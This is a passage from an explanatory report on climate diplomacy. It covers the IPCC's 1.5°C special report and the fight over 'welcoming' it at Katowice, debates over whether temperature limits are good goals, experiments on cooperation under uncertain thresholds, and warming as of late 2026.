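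American negotiators in Paris had worked to keep out of the agreement anything that would need the consent of Congress. This let President Obama join on his own authority in 2016, and it let President Trump withdraw in the same way, for the first time in 2020. President Biden rejoined within weeks of taking office in 2021.

Returning again could be harder. Only parties to the Framework Convention can join the Paris Agreement, so after the second exit a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. The Senate approved that treaty in 1992, and American lawyers disagree about whether it would have to vote again. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and 18 House members travelled to Antalya to argue for a return, but they cannot make that happen while Trump is in office.

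A state that leaves the treaties must still prevent serious harm to the climate. The International Court of Justice found that this duty also exists under customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. Enforcing this duty against the United States would be difficult, because the country has not accepted the court's general jurisdiction since the 1980s and other states could rarely sue it there without its consent.

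## Why did some states refuse to welcome the 2018 report on 1.5°C?

Governments adopted the 1.5°C limit in Paris and only then invited the IPCC to report, in 2018, on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and the emissions paths that would keep to the limit. The 2013–2015 review had been able to judge those effects only roughly.

In *The Carbon Brief Interview* (Hickman, 2018), Ayman Shasly, a Saudi negotiator who was at the Paris talks, described how the request for the report came about. The convention's secretariat had measured states' first climate plans only against 2°C, and the small island states asked why it had not used 1.5°C as well. When others replied that the research did not exist, the island states proposed asking the IPCC to supply it.

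### Should the IPCC have accepted?

In *Climate Science for Policy?*, a doctoral thesis on the IPCC, Livingston (2018) writes that the request for the report surprised many climate scientists. The panel describes its work as relevant to policy but never prescriptive, and Livingston writes that the request challenged the panel's norms of objectivity and detachment.

The geographer Hulme (2016), in *1.5C and climate research after the Paris Agreement*, thought the IPCC could legitimately decline to write the report. He expected the effects of an extra half degree on particular places to be indistinguishable from the noise of complex natural and social systems. The IPCC cannot commission research, and he doubted 30 months was long enough for scientists to do the missing studies and the panel to assess them. He also warned researchers against letting a narrow political agenda direct their work.

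Hulme nevertheless expected the panel to agree, because governments own it and its new chairman, Hoesung Lee, wanted it to concentrate on solutions. The IPCC accepted the invitation in April 2016.

The shortage of research was less serious than Hulme had feared. The authors assessed more than 6,000 references and finished 18 months after they first met to discuss the outline, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018* (2018). They too had worried about having too little to assess, and were surprised by the number of new studies. Hulme's concern about politics steering research is harder to dismiss, since scientists did much of this work because governments had asked for it. But governments chose only the question, and the authors could still have found that half a degree made little difference.

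The sociologists Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist raise another objection in a chapter of De Pryck and Hulme's *Influence* (2022). The IPCC had to describe ways of reaching the limit, and many of its emissions paths relied on more nuclear power or on burning crops for energy and burying the carbon dioxide, which nobody had tried on a large scale. Lidskog and Sundqvist argue that readers will assume the IPCC recommends any technology included in these paths. This objection is weakened by the IPCC's presenting several paths with different technologies, but all of them assumed that economies could keep growing while emissions fell.

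### What the IPCC found in 2018

The IPCC published its special report in October 2018. The table shows its main comparisons.

| | 1.5°C of warming | 2°C of warming |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of warm-water coral reefs | 70–90% | More than 99% |
| Sea level rise by 2100 | 0.26–0.77 m | About 0.1 m more |
| Arctic summers without sea ice | About one per century | At least one per decade |
| People often exposed to extreme heatwaves | – | About 420 million more than at 1.5°C |
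| Plant species losing over half their climatic range | 8% | 16% |
| Cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2030, from 2010 | About 45% | About 25% |
| Net zero carbon dioxide emissions | Around 2050 | Around 2070 |

Governments did not specify in Paris how far emissions must fall to meet the 1.5°C limit, and the 2018 report supplied a figure. To stay below the limit, or exceed it by no more than about 0.1°C before returning, the world would have to cut its emissions of all greenhouse gases to 25–30 billion tonnes a year by 2030. That is about half the 55 billion tonnes that states' first plans implied.

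The findings supported small islands' campaign, but Climate Analytics' *Key Messages for Small Island Developing States* (2018) points out that the IPCC expected the islands to face multiple, interrelated risks even at 1.5°C.

Later research changed some of these results. In its 2021 report on physical science, the IPCC estimated the difference in sea level in 2100 at about 7 centimetres, close to the earlier figure. It was more pessimistic about the Arctic Ocean, which it judged would probably be almost free of ice in at least one September before 2050 even if governments cut emissions very rapidly. It also used a different measure of heat, estimating that a day so hot that it once came about every ten years on land would come about four times a decade at 1.5°C and between five and six times at 2°C.

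The outlook for coral worsened most. In 2022 Adele Dixon and colleagues calculated that at 1.5°C only 0.2 per cent of reef areas would have enough time to recover between marine heatwaves. If they are right, limiting warming to 1.5°C instead of 2°C would save far fewer reefs than the IPCC thought in 2018.

The IPCC's 2022 volume on cutting emissions kept similar benchmarks, with carbon dioxide emissions needing to fall 48 per cent below the 2019 level by 2030 and reach net zero in the early 2050s. But it found that such paths had become less likely on average to keep warming to 1.5°C, because emissions had kept rising since 2017.

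### The dispute at Katowice

Governments had already argued over the findings in October 2018, when they met in Incheon, South Korea, to approve the summary. Saudi Arabia wanted the introduction to include a general paragraph on gaps in knowledge. Saint Lucia objected that the report covered 6,000 studies, and the delegates settled on a sentence saying that the summary identified gaps where they arose. They argued through the last night over whether the summary should mention the Paris Agreement. The final text mentioned it, and Saudi Arabia and Egypt registered reservations. The United States let the panel accept the report but said this did not mean it endorsed the findings.

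Two months later the convention's committee for scientific advice took up the report at COP24 in Katowice, Poland. Its chair, Paul Watkinson of France, had proposed wording in which the committee "noted" the report and "welcomed" the experts' efforts. At the closing meeting on 8 December, transcribed in REDD-Monitor's *A storm in a Katowice tea cup* (2018), the Maldives, speaking for the small islands, asked the committee to welcome the report itself. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 8 December 2018* (2018), the EU, Canada, Norway, South Africa and the groups representing the least developed countries and several Latin American states agreed. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait wanted to keep "noted".

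The Saudi delegate said he could bring "a whole host of countries" to speak on his side too, and refused to discuss the change until the islands formally objected to the chair's text. Saint Kitts and Nevis then objected. Its delegate said that if anything was ludicrous, it was that the parties could not welcome a report they had requested, and people in the room applauded.

After delegates had huddled for more than an hour, Watkinson offered a compromise. The committee would drop the sentence that noted the report and welcome only "the efforts of the IPCC experts". The EU, Colombia, the Maldives and Ethiopia rejected this as too weak. Because there was no consensus, the item moved to the next session under rule 16 of the draft rules of procedure.

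Newspapers blamed the four oil producers, which had blocked the stronger verb, "welcomed". But all four were ready to adopt the chair's original text, and the report's supporters rejected both that text and the compromise. Under the consensus rule, the majority could refuse weaker wording but could not impose "welcomed".

Ministers agreed on a compromise in the second week. The decision, published in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-fourth session* (2019), "welcomes the timely completion" of the report. It also thanks the IPCC for a report "reflecting the best available science", invites states to use it in their discussions and asks the scientific committee to consider it in June 2019. C2ES's *Outcomes of the U.N. Climate Change Conference in Katowice* explains that negotiators removed language summarizing the key findings. The United States and its three allies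 therefore accepted praise for the science but kept the report's figures out of the decision.

### What was at stake in one verb

A COP expresses approval when it welcomes a document, but not when it only notes one, as it did with the Copenhagen Accord. Neither verb would have obliged any state to cut emissions, but negotiators fight over such words because they quote agreed language in later talks. If the parties had welcomed the report, the islands could have cited its 45 per cent cut by 2030 as an accepted standard for the new climate plans due by 2020. The islands were asking for plans in line with 1.5°C at the same conference.

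The US State Department said that welcoming the report "would denote endorsement", as quoted in Inquirer's *200 countries in climate summit 'welcome' scientific report*. The Trump administration was planning to leave the Paris Agreement and did not want to endorse a case for faster emissions cuts. Russia's delegate welcomed the work behind the report but saw no need to welcome the report itself. Kuwait simply supported the chair's text.

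Shasly gave the fullest explanation. He told Hickman that welcoming the report would give "legitimacy" to incomplete science, and complained that governments had received a new draft of the summary only twelve hours before the October meeting. Earth Negotiations Bulletin confirms that a revised draft appeared the day before, and India, Egypt and several other countries shared the complaint. But the authors provided a version with the changes marked, and delegates then spent nearly a week on it. Incomplete science is also a weak reason, since the IPCC states its confidence in each finding, and the committee could have welcomed the report while listing what remained unknown.

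His argument about fairness was stronger. He said the report made 1.5°C look achievable if everyone acted together, without showing what it would cost developing countries or how much more the historic polluters should do to leave room for them. Global benchmarks do leave that out. But governments had asked the IPCC for global paths, and in Paris they had refused to divide the effort. The least developed countries, which have the best claim to more room for development, wanted to welcome the report. Climate Home News reported that the dispute had alienated Saudi Arabia from other developing countries.

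Shasly also objected that governments were now "telling science what to do". Hulme had a similar worry, but he concluded that scientists should be cautious about such requests, whereas Saudi Arabia had joined the consensus to request the report and then objected to welcoming it.

Supporters argued that they had requested the report and that governments had already accepted it in October. The Maldives asked what signal it would send to the world "if we cannot welcome the best available science". The EU was also concerned about precedent and wanted clear language that would apply to future IPCC reports as well.

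### How the discussion ended in Bonn

The scientific committee returned to the report in Bonn in June 2019. Saudi Arabia had questioned whether the report needed its own agenda item. The Third World Network's *Controversy over the IPCC's 1.5°C Special Report (SR1.5)* describes a "gentlemen's agreement" that delegates reached behind closed doors before the session. The report got its own item, on the understanding that the discussion would end at that session whether or not the parties agreed on anything of substance.

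This favoured states that wanted no substantive text, because they only had to wait, while those that wanted one now had ten days to persuade everybody.

Delegates held seven rounds of informal talks. The draft of 26 June, in UNFCCC's *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Special Report on Global Warming of 1.5°C* (2019), included text that each side wanted. One paragraph gave the figure of 25–30 billion tonnes for 2030. Several others, which Saudi Arabia wanted, raised concerns about gaps in knowledge and uncertain methods. When the EU proposed a shorter version of these paragraphs late in the talks, Saudi Arabia refused to look at it, India called it a "bolt from the blue", and the talks ran out of time.

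Lois Young of Belize, who chaired the islands' alliance, said that disregarding or qualifying the best available science was "tantamount to climate denialism", according to *Big energy discussion 'scrubbed from record' at UN climate talks* (Wild Singapore News, 2019). The islands at first resisted the chair's fallback text, and some parties threatened to break the agreement. They eventually accepted five short paragraphs, which the UNFCCC published on 27 June. In them, the committee thanked the IPCC again for "the best available science", noted the views expressed and declared its work on the item completed. The text omitted the emissions figure and the list of gaps.

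### Net zero by 2050

A British law requiring net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050 came into force on the day the Bonn session closed. A week after the IPCC published its report, the government had asked its climate advisers to reconsider the country's target. EU leaders endorsed climate neutrality by 2050 that December, though Poland did not commit itself. China announced a 2060 target in 2020, and India announced a 2070 target in 2021.

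The four states that had opposed "welcoming" the report later set net-zero targets. In October 2021, Saudi Arabia and Russia announced targets for 2060, and Kuwait chose the same year in 2022. The United States adopted a 2050 target under President Biden, which President Trump has since abandoned. Saudi Arabia's target covers emissions inside the kingdom but not those from burning the oil it exports.

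Governments find it easier to accept a distant net-zero date that they set themselves than an emissions cut of nearly half within a decade. Most net-zero targets are non-binding pledges, and many governments lack the policies to meet them, according to E&E News' *What the IPCC really says about 1.5 C*.

The COP also included the benchmarks in its own decisions. In Glasgow in 2021, the parties recognized that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reaching net zero around mid-century. In the same decisions they "welcomed" the IPCC's latest volume, on physical science. In Dubai in 2023 they adopted newer figures, a cut in all greenhouse gases of 43 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2035. Saudi Arabia and Russia joined the consensus both times. Neither text required any particular state to make these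 global cuts.

*Taking science by surprise* describes how 1.5°C turned from an unrealistic political target into a symbol of climate action (Livingston and Rummukainen, 2020). Béatrice Cointe, who wrote a history of the target with Hélène Guillemot, asked how something "almost impossible" had become the point of reference, according to Prothom Alo's *Dreaming the impossible dream*. The IPCC's work probably helped bring about this change by giving campaigners and ministers dates and percentages to repeat, and by calculating paths that showed the target was still physically possible.

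The paths assumed that emissions would start falling almost at once, but the world emitted more carbon dioxide in 2025 than in 2010. Meeting the 45 per cent benchmark would now mean halving emissions in about five years. China and India, which produce about 40 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, have set net-zero dates of 2060 and 2070. On that schedule, the world can reach net zero in 2050 only if other countries are by then removing more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit, and governments have not agreed which countries would do this.

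## Were the numbers a good choice of goal?

Governments have reaffirmed the 2°C and 1.5°C limits at successive conferences, but emissions have stayed far above the paths that would meet them. Supporters of the limits blame governments for this, while some critics fault the limits and argue that a different kind of goal would have achieved more.

### A number that no government controls

In October 2014, fourteen months before the Paris conference, the political scientist David Victor and the physicist Charles Kennel published a commentary in *Nature* urging governments to drop the 2°C goal. *‘Ditch the 2° C Warming Goal’*, an account by their university, UC San Diego, summarizes their argument that governments can limit fossil fuels or set up carbon markets but cannot set the temperature, so accepting 2°C commits a minister to no particular task. Kennel said that diplomats who negotiate a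 temperature goal "do not know what they are signing up to". They argued that the goal had let politicians pretend to be acting and neglect adaptation. They also considered surface temperature a poor gauge of stress on the climate, because it had barely risen since 1998 while the oceans kept absorbing heat.

The argument about the stalled temperature has not held up. The climate physicist Stefan Rahmstorf pointed out in *Limiting global warming to 2 °C* (2014) that 1998 had an exceptionally strong El Niño, and that annual temperatures usually differ from the long-term trend by only about 0.1°C. In 2024 the annual average reached 1.55°C above the pre-industrial level.

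The argument about control is harder to answer. Rahmstorf defended a temperature limit because most kinds of harm depend on temperature. Concentrations are closer to what governments control but further from the harm, and estimates of climate sensitivity differed by a factor of three. If scientists revised their estimate, governments would have to renegotiate a concentration limit but could keep a temperature limit and adjust only the emissions path.

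In a post in The New York Times (2014), Victor replied that people set goals to change behaviour, and that this works only if the goals are tied to things institutions can change within a few years. He could think of no complex area of regulation that relied on a single indicator, and he gave central banking as an example of one that did not.

That example partly weakens his argument. Many central banks have one headline target, inflation of about 2 per cent. Inflation, like temperature, responds to decisions after a delay, and the banks consult many other indicators when setting policy. But a central bank has an interest rate and the authority to change it, and the COP has neither. The problem Victor identified would therefore remain if governments replaced temperature with another global indicator.

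The two sides also disagreed about whether 2°C was achievable. Victor and Kennel called it "effectively unachievable". Rahmstorf called that view political pessimism and cited the IPCC's median estimate that meeting the limit would reduce annual consumption growth by 0.06 percentage points. Victor answered that such estimates rest on very optimistic assumptions. Both had a point, since the low-cost scenarios assumed that every country would cooperate, which Victor and Kennel doubted.

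### Safe, or merely round?

Shortly before the Paris conference, Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues argued in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* that global temperature was the best available quantity for a target. People have measured it for more than a century, scientists understand how emissions change it, it relates to harm, and it is easy to explain. But they said that no scientific assessment had clearly justified 2°C as a safe limit, contrary to what the public believed.

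They were right about safety but went too far in adding that no assessment had ever recommended a particular target. The 1990 workshop and the German council had both recommended 2°C.

They also looked for a natural threshold, found little evidence of one, and concluded that the 2°C limit was a compromise between what governments found desirable and what they found possible. Very hot days become about six times as common at 1°C of warming and more than twenty times as common at 2°C, so harm accelerates with no obvious point at which to set a limit. Particular systems, such as the Greenland ice sheet, may have thresholds, but these lie at different and uncertain temperatures.

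Knutti and colleagues thought the argument over 1.5°C and 2°C was largely beside the point, because the immediate decisions were much the same for both. They wrote, "We need to agree how to start, not where to end mitigation". That was reasonable advice in 2015 but is less so now. At the present rate of emissions, the remaining carbon budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C would last about three years and the one for 2°C about twenty-five, so the two limits call for very different policies.

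In *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. repeats the German council's calculation with newer data. The council took the warmest point of the last warm period between ice ages, 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level, and added half a degree to get 2°C. The IPCC's 2021 report put that period at 0.5 to 1.5°C above pre-industrial. Pielke adds half a degree to the lower figure and concludes that the limit should have been 1°C, which the world has already passed.

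He reaches 1°C only by using the bottom of the IPCC's range. The middle gives 1.5°C, and the top gives 2°C again, which is the figure to use here because the council wanted the top of the natural range. His exercise shows that the council's method can justify almost any limit between 1 and 2°C. That supports his claim that the number is arbitrary, but not the number he proposes instead.

An arbitrary number can still be useful, and Richard Betts compared it to a speed limit. Pielke himself cites research on "anchoring devices", ideas that stay fixed while the science changes, so that policy does not have to be remade with every new finding. But the risk associated with a fixed number can grow unnoticed, as it did when experts revised the burning embers diagram.

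### A goal that belongs to everyone

The German political scientist Oliver Geden thinks governments like temperature limits because the limits require so little of each of them. In *The Paris Agreement and the inherent inconsistency of climate policymaking* (2016), he complained that few climate researchers understood the political reasons for setting long-term targets. In a shorter essay the same year, he argued that no scientific formula can divide the global effort fairly, so every government can declare that its policies fit the limit. Only the world as a whole can meet or miss the limit, so no country is responsible for missing it. Geden considers inconsistency between leaders' words and actions a normal part of politics, though the usual remedy is to demand that they match. Leaders win approval as soon as they set a bold target, while the policies to meet it are expensive and lose votes.

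Geden's account describes the record since 2009 well. But governments refused to divide the effort among themselves at both Copenhagen and Paris, so holding out for a goal with national shares would probably have left them with no goal. The limits have also caused governments more trouble than Geden implies, because judges have cited them in rulings against the Dutch and Swiss governments.

To close the loophole, Ganti, Fuss and colleagues (2026) call for a scientific basis for establishing each nation's responsibilities once the world has passed 1.5°C, in *Exceeding 1.5 °C requires rethinking accountability in climate policy*. Scientists can calculate each nation's share under any stated principle of fairness, but governments would still have to agree on the principle.

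### Deadlines

After the IPCC's 2018 report, campaigners turned its benchmark for 2030 into a warning that the world had twelve years left to save itself. In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues urged the IPCC to challenge such claims openly. A fixed deadline suggests that action is pointless once the date has passed. People may give up, stop believing scientists when no sudden disaster follows, or accept drastic measures they would otherwise reject.

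In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote in *Nature* that the Paris goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising after 2020, or even stayed level. When that deadline arrived, Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked what should happen next. Emissions in 2025 were higher than in 2020, and governments have kept both limits as goals.

Defenders of the limits can fairly say that the IPCC set no date for the end of the world and that each tenth of a degree matters before and after 1.5°C. But a temperature limit still encourages the idea of a deadline, because it implies a carbon budget, and a budget that is nearly used up implies a date. Mike Hulme, who wrote the 2019 article with Asayama, told Grist that the 1.5°C goal was "always impossible to achieve", or very nearly so, and had painted the world into a corner. The article warns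 about how people might react but doesn't measure how they have reacted, so the danger of fatalism is plausible but unproven.

### Why a known threshold would help

The theoretical case for building climate policy around a limit depends on what happens at the limit. Cutting emissions is usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by leaving the work to others, although all would be better off if all did it. But if catastrophe begins at a point that everyone knows, and every country's effort is needed to avoid it, a country that slacks off brings the catastrophe on itself. In that case, the economist Scott Barrett wrote in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, "nature herself enforces an agreement". The problem becomes one of coordination, because each country wants to do its share as long as the others do theirs.

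Economists and biologists have tested this with real money. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues reported an experiment with thirty groups of six students. Each student received €40 and paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If a group collected €120, or €20 per student, its members kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they all lost that money with a probability they knew in advance.

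Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk of loss was 90%, one did when it was 50%, and none did when it was 10%. Paying a fair share left a player with €20 for certain. Paying nothing and missing the target left an average of €4 at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. The players with a 10% risk were therefore sensible to keep their money. Those with a 90% risk had every reason to cooperate, but half the groups still narrowly missed the target.

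### When the threshold is uncertain

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, examined what happens when players, unlike Milinski's, do not know how much they have to collect. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten, and ten groups played each of four versions of the game. Each student had €11 to spend and another €20 that they could lose but not spend. A student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost about €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and announced their own contributions, but neither was binding.

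The table shows the average group totals, in chips.

| Version of the game | Proposed | Pledged | Contributed | Groups avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold of 150, loss of €10–20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold of 100–200, loss of €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold of 100–200, loss of €10–20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

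Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but cooperation collapsed when the position of the threshold was uncertain, even though the players promised more than before. In both failures with a known threshold, one player bought far fewer chips than promised.

The collapse follows from the prices. When everyone knows that the threshold is 150 chips and the group is on course to reach it exactly, a player who withholds one expensive chip saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one chip changes the chance of reaching it by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15. Each chip also pays the player €0.05, so contributing an expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.20. Every player can make this calculation, so the group falls short.

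By the same reasoning cooperation should survive a small amount of uncertainty. A player has a reason to buy the last chip only if

loss ÷ range of the threshold ≥ price of the chip − payment from the chip.

With these stakes, the range can be at most 15 ÷ 0.95, or 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared five versions with 100 students in each:

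| Possible threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145–155 version, the other six groups had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the 140–160 version, only slightly beyond the predicted dividing line, every group suffered it.

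Better science might therefore restore cooperation by narrowing the range of possible thresholds. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested this with 240 people in Australia, who played Milinski's ten-round game in groups of six. Each player had $40 and was certain to lose 90% of whatever remained if the group missed the threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received a warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 or to $108–132.

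Of the groups that knew the threshold, 90% collected at least $120, compared with 30% of those that stayed uncertain. The vague warning raised that 30% to only 40%, and the precise warning raised it to 70%, but with ten groups in each version, the gain from the precise warning could have been chance. Only 20% of the groups with the precise warning paid the $132, about $22 per person, that would have made them safe.

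Climate scientists cannot be that precise. Their estimates of the warming that would destabilize a large ice sheet differ by whole degrees, and by the logic of the 2014 experiment, this lets each country hope that its own emissions won't matter. Governments cited "the scientific view" in the Copenhagen Accord, and Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that negotiators wanted science to set the threshold because a limit chosen by politicians would not have been credible. But scientists had found no threshold at 2°C, so the number could not encourage cooperation as the 150-chip threshold did in the experiment. It may have helped a little, since Hurlstone and colleagues note that players in an earlier experiment contributed more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

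The players were students with equal wealth and nearly equal power, playing for about €30. The climate talks take place every year, and a few of the states involved produce most of the emissions. Barrett and Dannenberg expected that countries might emit more than they had pledged at Copenhagen. The UN Environment Programme found in 2019 that the G20 countries as a group were on track to meet those pledges, though it called the pledges limited. So states, unlike the students, made small promises and mostly kept them.

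### Did the goal bring projected warming down?

The strongest evidence for the limits is that the outlook has improved since governments adopted them. Simon Stiell, who heads the UN climate secretariat, credits UN climate cooperation with much of this improvement (Stiell 2026, *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*). He said on 3 December 2026 that without that cooperation the world would be heading for "well over" 4°C, compared with about 2.6°C if governments carry out all their current pledges.

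His comparison sets a world without cooperation against a world in which governments keep every promise, and his statement gives no method for the 4°C. Comparing similar estimates is better. Just before Paris, Knutti and colleagues described the world as on a path to 3–5°C by 2100. A 2016 journal article, *The Paris Agreement*, estimated that the first national plans would lead to 3–4°C if governments fulfilled them, and today's equivalent is the 2.6°C. Climate Action Tracker, a research project that estimates where policies lead, found a similar fall in the warming expected from existing policies, from 3.6°C in its 2015 estimate to 2.6°C in 2025. On any of these measures, expected warming has fallen by about a degree, which is a great deal.

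Part of that fall has nothing to do with climate policy. Matthew Burgess and colleagues compared the IPCC's scenarios with what happened between 2005 and 2017. They found that emissions had grown more slowly than the scenarios without climate policy assumed, mostly because economic growth per person was also slower than assumed. Those scenarios also included a large expansion of coal that the International Energy Agency no longer expected. In 2014 the IPCC had used such scenarios to project 3.7 to 4.8°C of warming by 2100, so the "4°C world" was partly a forecast that had been too high from the beginning.

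Revised methods account for a smaller part of the fall in projected warming. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme lowered its estimate of warming if countries fully meet their pledges by about 0.3°C from the year before, and attributed 0.1°C of this to changes in its calculations.

Cheaper technology matters more, and government policy helped bring prices down. Goksin Kavlak and colleagues studied why solar modules became 97 per cent cheaper between 1980 and 2012, and attributed about 60 per cent of the fall to policies that enlarged the market. That fall came before the Paris Agreement. Germany began its large solar subsidies in 2000, when 2°C was already the EU's declared limit but EU leaders had not yet attached emissions cuts to it. In 2007 those leaders reaffirmed the limit and adopted a binding renewable energy target at the same summit, so the European goal may have helped make solar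 power cheaper. But Germany also wanted new industries and an alternative to nuclear power.

National climate laws have also cut emissions. Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser examined legislation in 133 countries and estimated that by 2016 it was saving 5.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If those savings continued unchanged until 2100, they would add up to about 500 billion tonnes and lower warming by roughly 0.2°C. But the study cannot show whether legislators would have passed these laws without a global temperature goal.

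Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement within a few years, so researchers have no comparable group of countries outside it. The goal's influence is clearest in the net-zero targets that spread after 2018, because they use the IPCC's date for 1.5°C. Those targets are the least reliable part of the improvement in projected warming. In 2023 Rogelj, in *Overconfidence in overshoot*, gave a central estimate of 2.4°C for 2100 but warned that many long-term targets lacked credible plans. The goal probably deserves some of the credit, but Stiell's claim that it deserves all of it goes well beyond the evidence.

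### Other goals governments could have chosen

Victor and Kennel proposed tracking a set of "planetary vital signs", such as the heat stored in the oceans, Arctic temperatures, greenhouse gas concentrations and an index of extreme weather. These would capture harm that is not reflected in the global average temperature.

Ocean heat and an index of extreme events have serious defects as goals. Knutti and colleagues point out that measurements of ocean heat are short and uncertain, particularly before the 2000s, and reveal little about conditions on land. Rahmstorf explained that the deep ocean will keep absorbing heat for at least a thousand years, rather than releasing it within decades or centuries as Victor and Kennel had reasoned. Extreme events are rare by definition, so an index of them would fluctuate far more than the temperature record, which Victor and Kennel had criticized for its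 pauses.

Governments would also have to agree on which signs to include and how to weigh them. If they required every sign to stay within bounds, the strictest limit would determine how much action was needed, and the goal would become harder to meet than 2°C. Extra indicators can help without replacing temperature. The German council, for example, proposed limiting ocean acidity and capping sea level rise at 1 metre, alongside the 2°C limit.

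A goal expressed as an action answers Geden's complaint better. He has argued for making net zero emissions the main target, because each country can adopt it and outsiders can see whether that country's emissions are falling. Pielke would prefer a goal of ending the use of fossil fuels for energy. In January 2026 Kwesi Quagraine, Mark Lynas and Erle Ellis argued in *Nature* that clean-energy targets must replace temperature limits as the world passes 1.5°C, according to CleanTechnica (2026). Lynas had advised President Nasheed of the Maldives at Copenhagen.

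Clean energy is the most successful part of climate policy. Stiell reports that renewables made up more than 85 per cent of the power capacity added worldwide last year, and in 2023 governments agreed to triple the world's renewable capacity by 2030. A minister can understand such a target and meet it within one term of office. But new solar farms cut emissions only if they displace coal, oil or gas, and a country can meet a renewables target while burning as much fossil fuel as before. The target also leaves out methane from cattle and carbon dioxide from cleared forests. Pielke's version avoids the problem of displacing fossil fuels, but it would face the oil exporters' veto.

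Economists have often favoured a common carbon price. With separate national targets, a country that cuts an extra tonne pays the whole cost and receives only its own small share of the benefit. If all countries commit to the same price, a country that agrees to raise it knows the others will cut more too. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, a player who bought one cheap chip alone spent €0.10 and got back €0.05, but if all ten players bought one, each spent €0.10 and got back €0.50.

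A carbon price is also a single number, so states could negotiate over it without dividing up a carbon budget. But they could quietly undo it by subsidizing fuel or cutting other energy taxes, and a uniform price burdens poor countries most unless rich ones compensate them. In 2025 carbon prices covered only about 28 per cent of global emissions, and they varied widely.

Any of these goals would still need something to stop states from free-riding. Barrett and Dannenberg point to treaties that changed the incentives. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, so countries gained by joining as long as others joined. The MARPOL treaty on pollution from ships set equipment standards for oil tankers, and the benefit of following them grew as more countries adopted them. Nordhaus proposed a similar "climate club" in 2015,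 whose members would share a carbon price and put a tariff on imports from everyone else. The main risk is that large countries would retaliate, and a tariff on all goods from China or the United States would be far more costly than a ban on trade in refrigerants.

Trade measures could have supported a temperature limit as easily as they could have supported a carbon price. Governments that adopted a carbon price or a technology target would still need a temperature limit, because choosing between a price of $50 and one of $200 would mean deciding how much warming to accept.

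## What happens when the 1.5°C limit is passed?

Governments have kept the 1.5°C limit in place through a decade of criticism, and warming is about to exceed it. At COP31 in Antalya in November 2026, they failed to agree on a response.

### Where warming stands

November 2026 was the first month on record to be more than 2°C warmer than the pre-industrial level. It was 2.05°C warmer, according to an analysis by the news agency AFP of data from Copernicus, the EU's climate monitoring programme, published in the Korea Herald's *World crosses 2C warming threshold in November* (2026). The most extreme day, 28 November, was 2.3°C warmer. A very strong El Niño added to the heat, and the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather expects another month or two above 2°C before the El Niño ends.

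The limits concern warming over decades, so a hot month breaks neither of them. Depending on the period, the same climate gives quite different figures:

| Period | Warming | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 2.05°C | Copernicus |
| January–September 2026 | about 1.47°C | World Meteorological Organization |
| 2024, the warmest year so far | about 1.55°C | World Meteorological Organization |
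| Average of 2023–2026 | expected to exceed 1.5°C | Copernicus |
| Human-caused warming in 2025 | 1.37°C | Forster and colleagues |
| Human-caused warming, average of 2016–2025 | 1.24°C | Forster and colleagues |

The figure for the first nine months of 2026 comes from WMO's *State of the climate in 2026* (2026) and excludes the record autumn heat. According to Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026), Copernicus considers it virtually certain that the full year will exceed 1.5°C, which would make 2026 the second year to do so. The WMO combines several datasets and tends to get slightly lower results than Copernicus, which put 2024 at 1.60°C. Warming is now so close to the limit that the choice of dataset can determine whether a given year exceeds it.

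Long-term warming is about 1.4°C, according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance news site. Human activity has recently warmed the world by roughly a quarter of a degree per decade. At that rate, long-term warming will reach 1.5°C around 2030.

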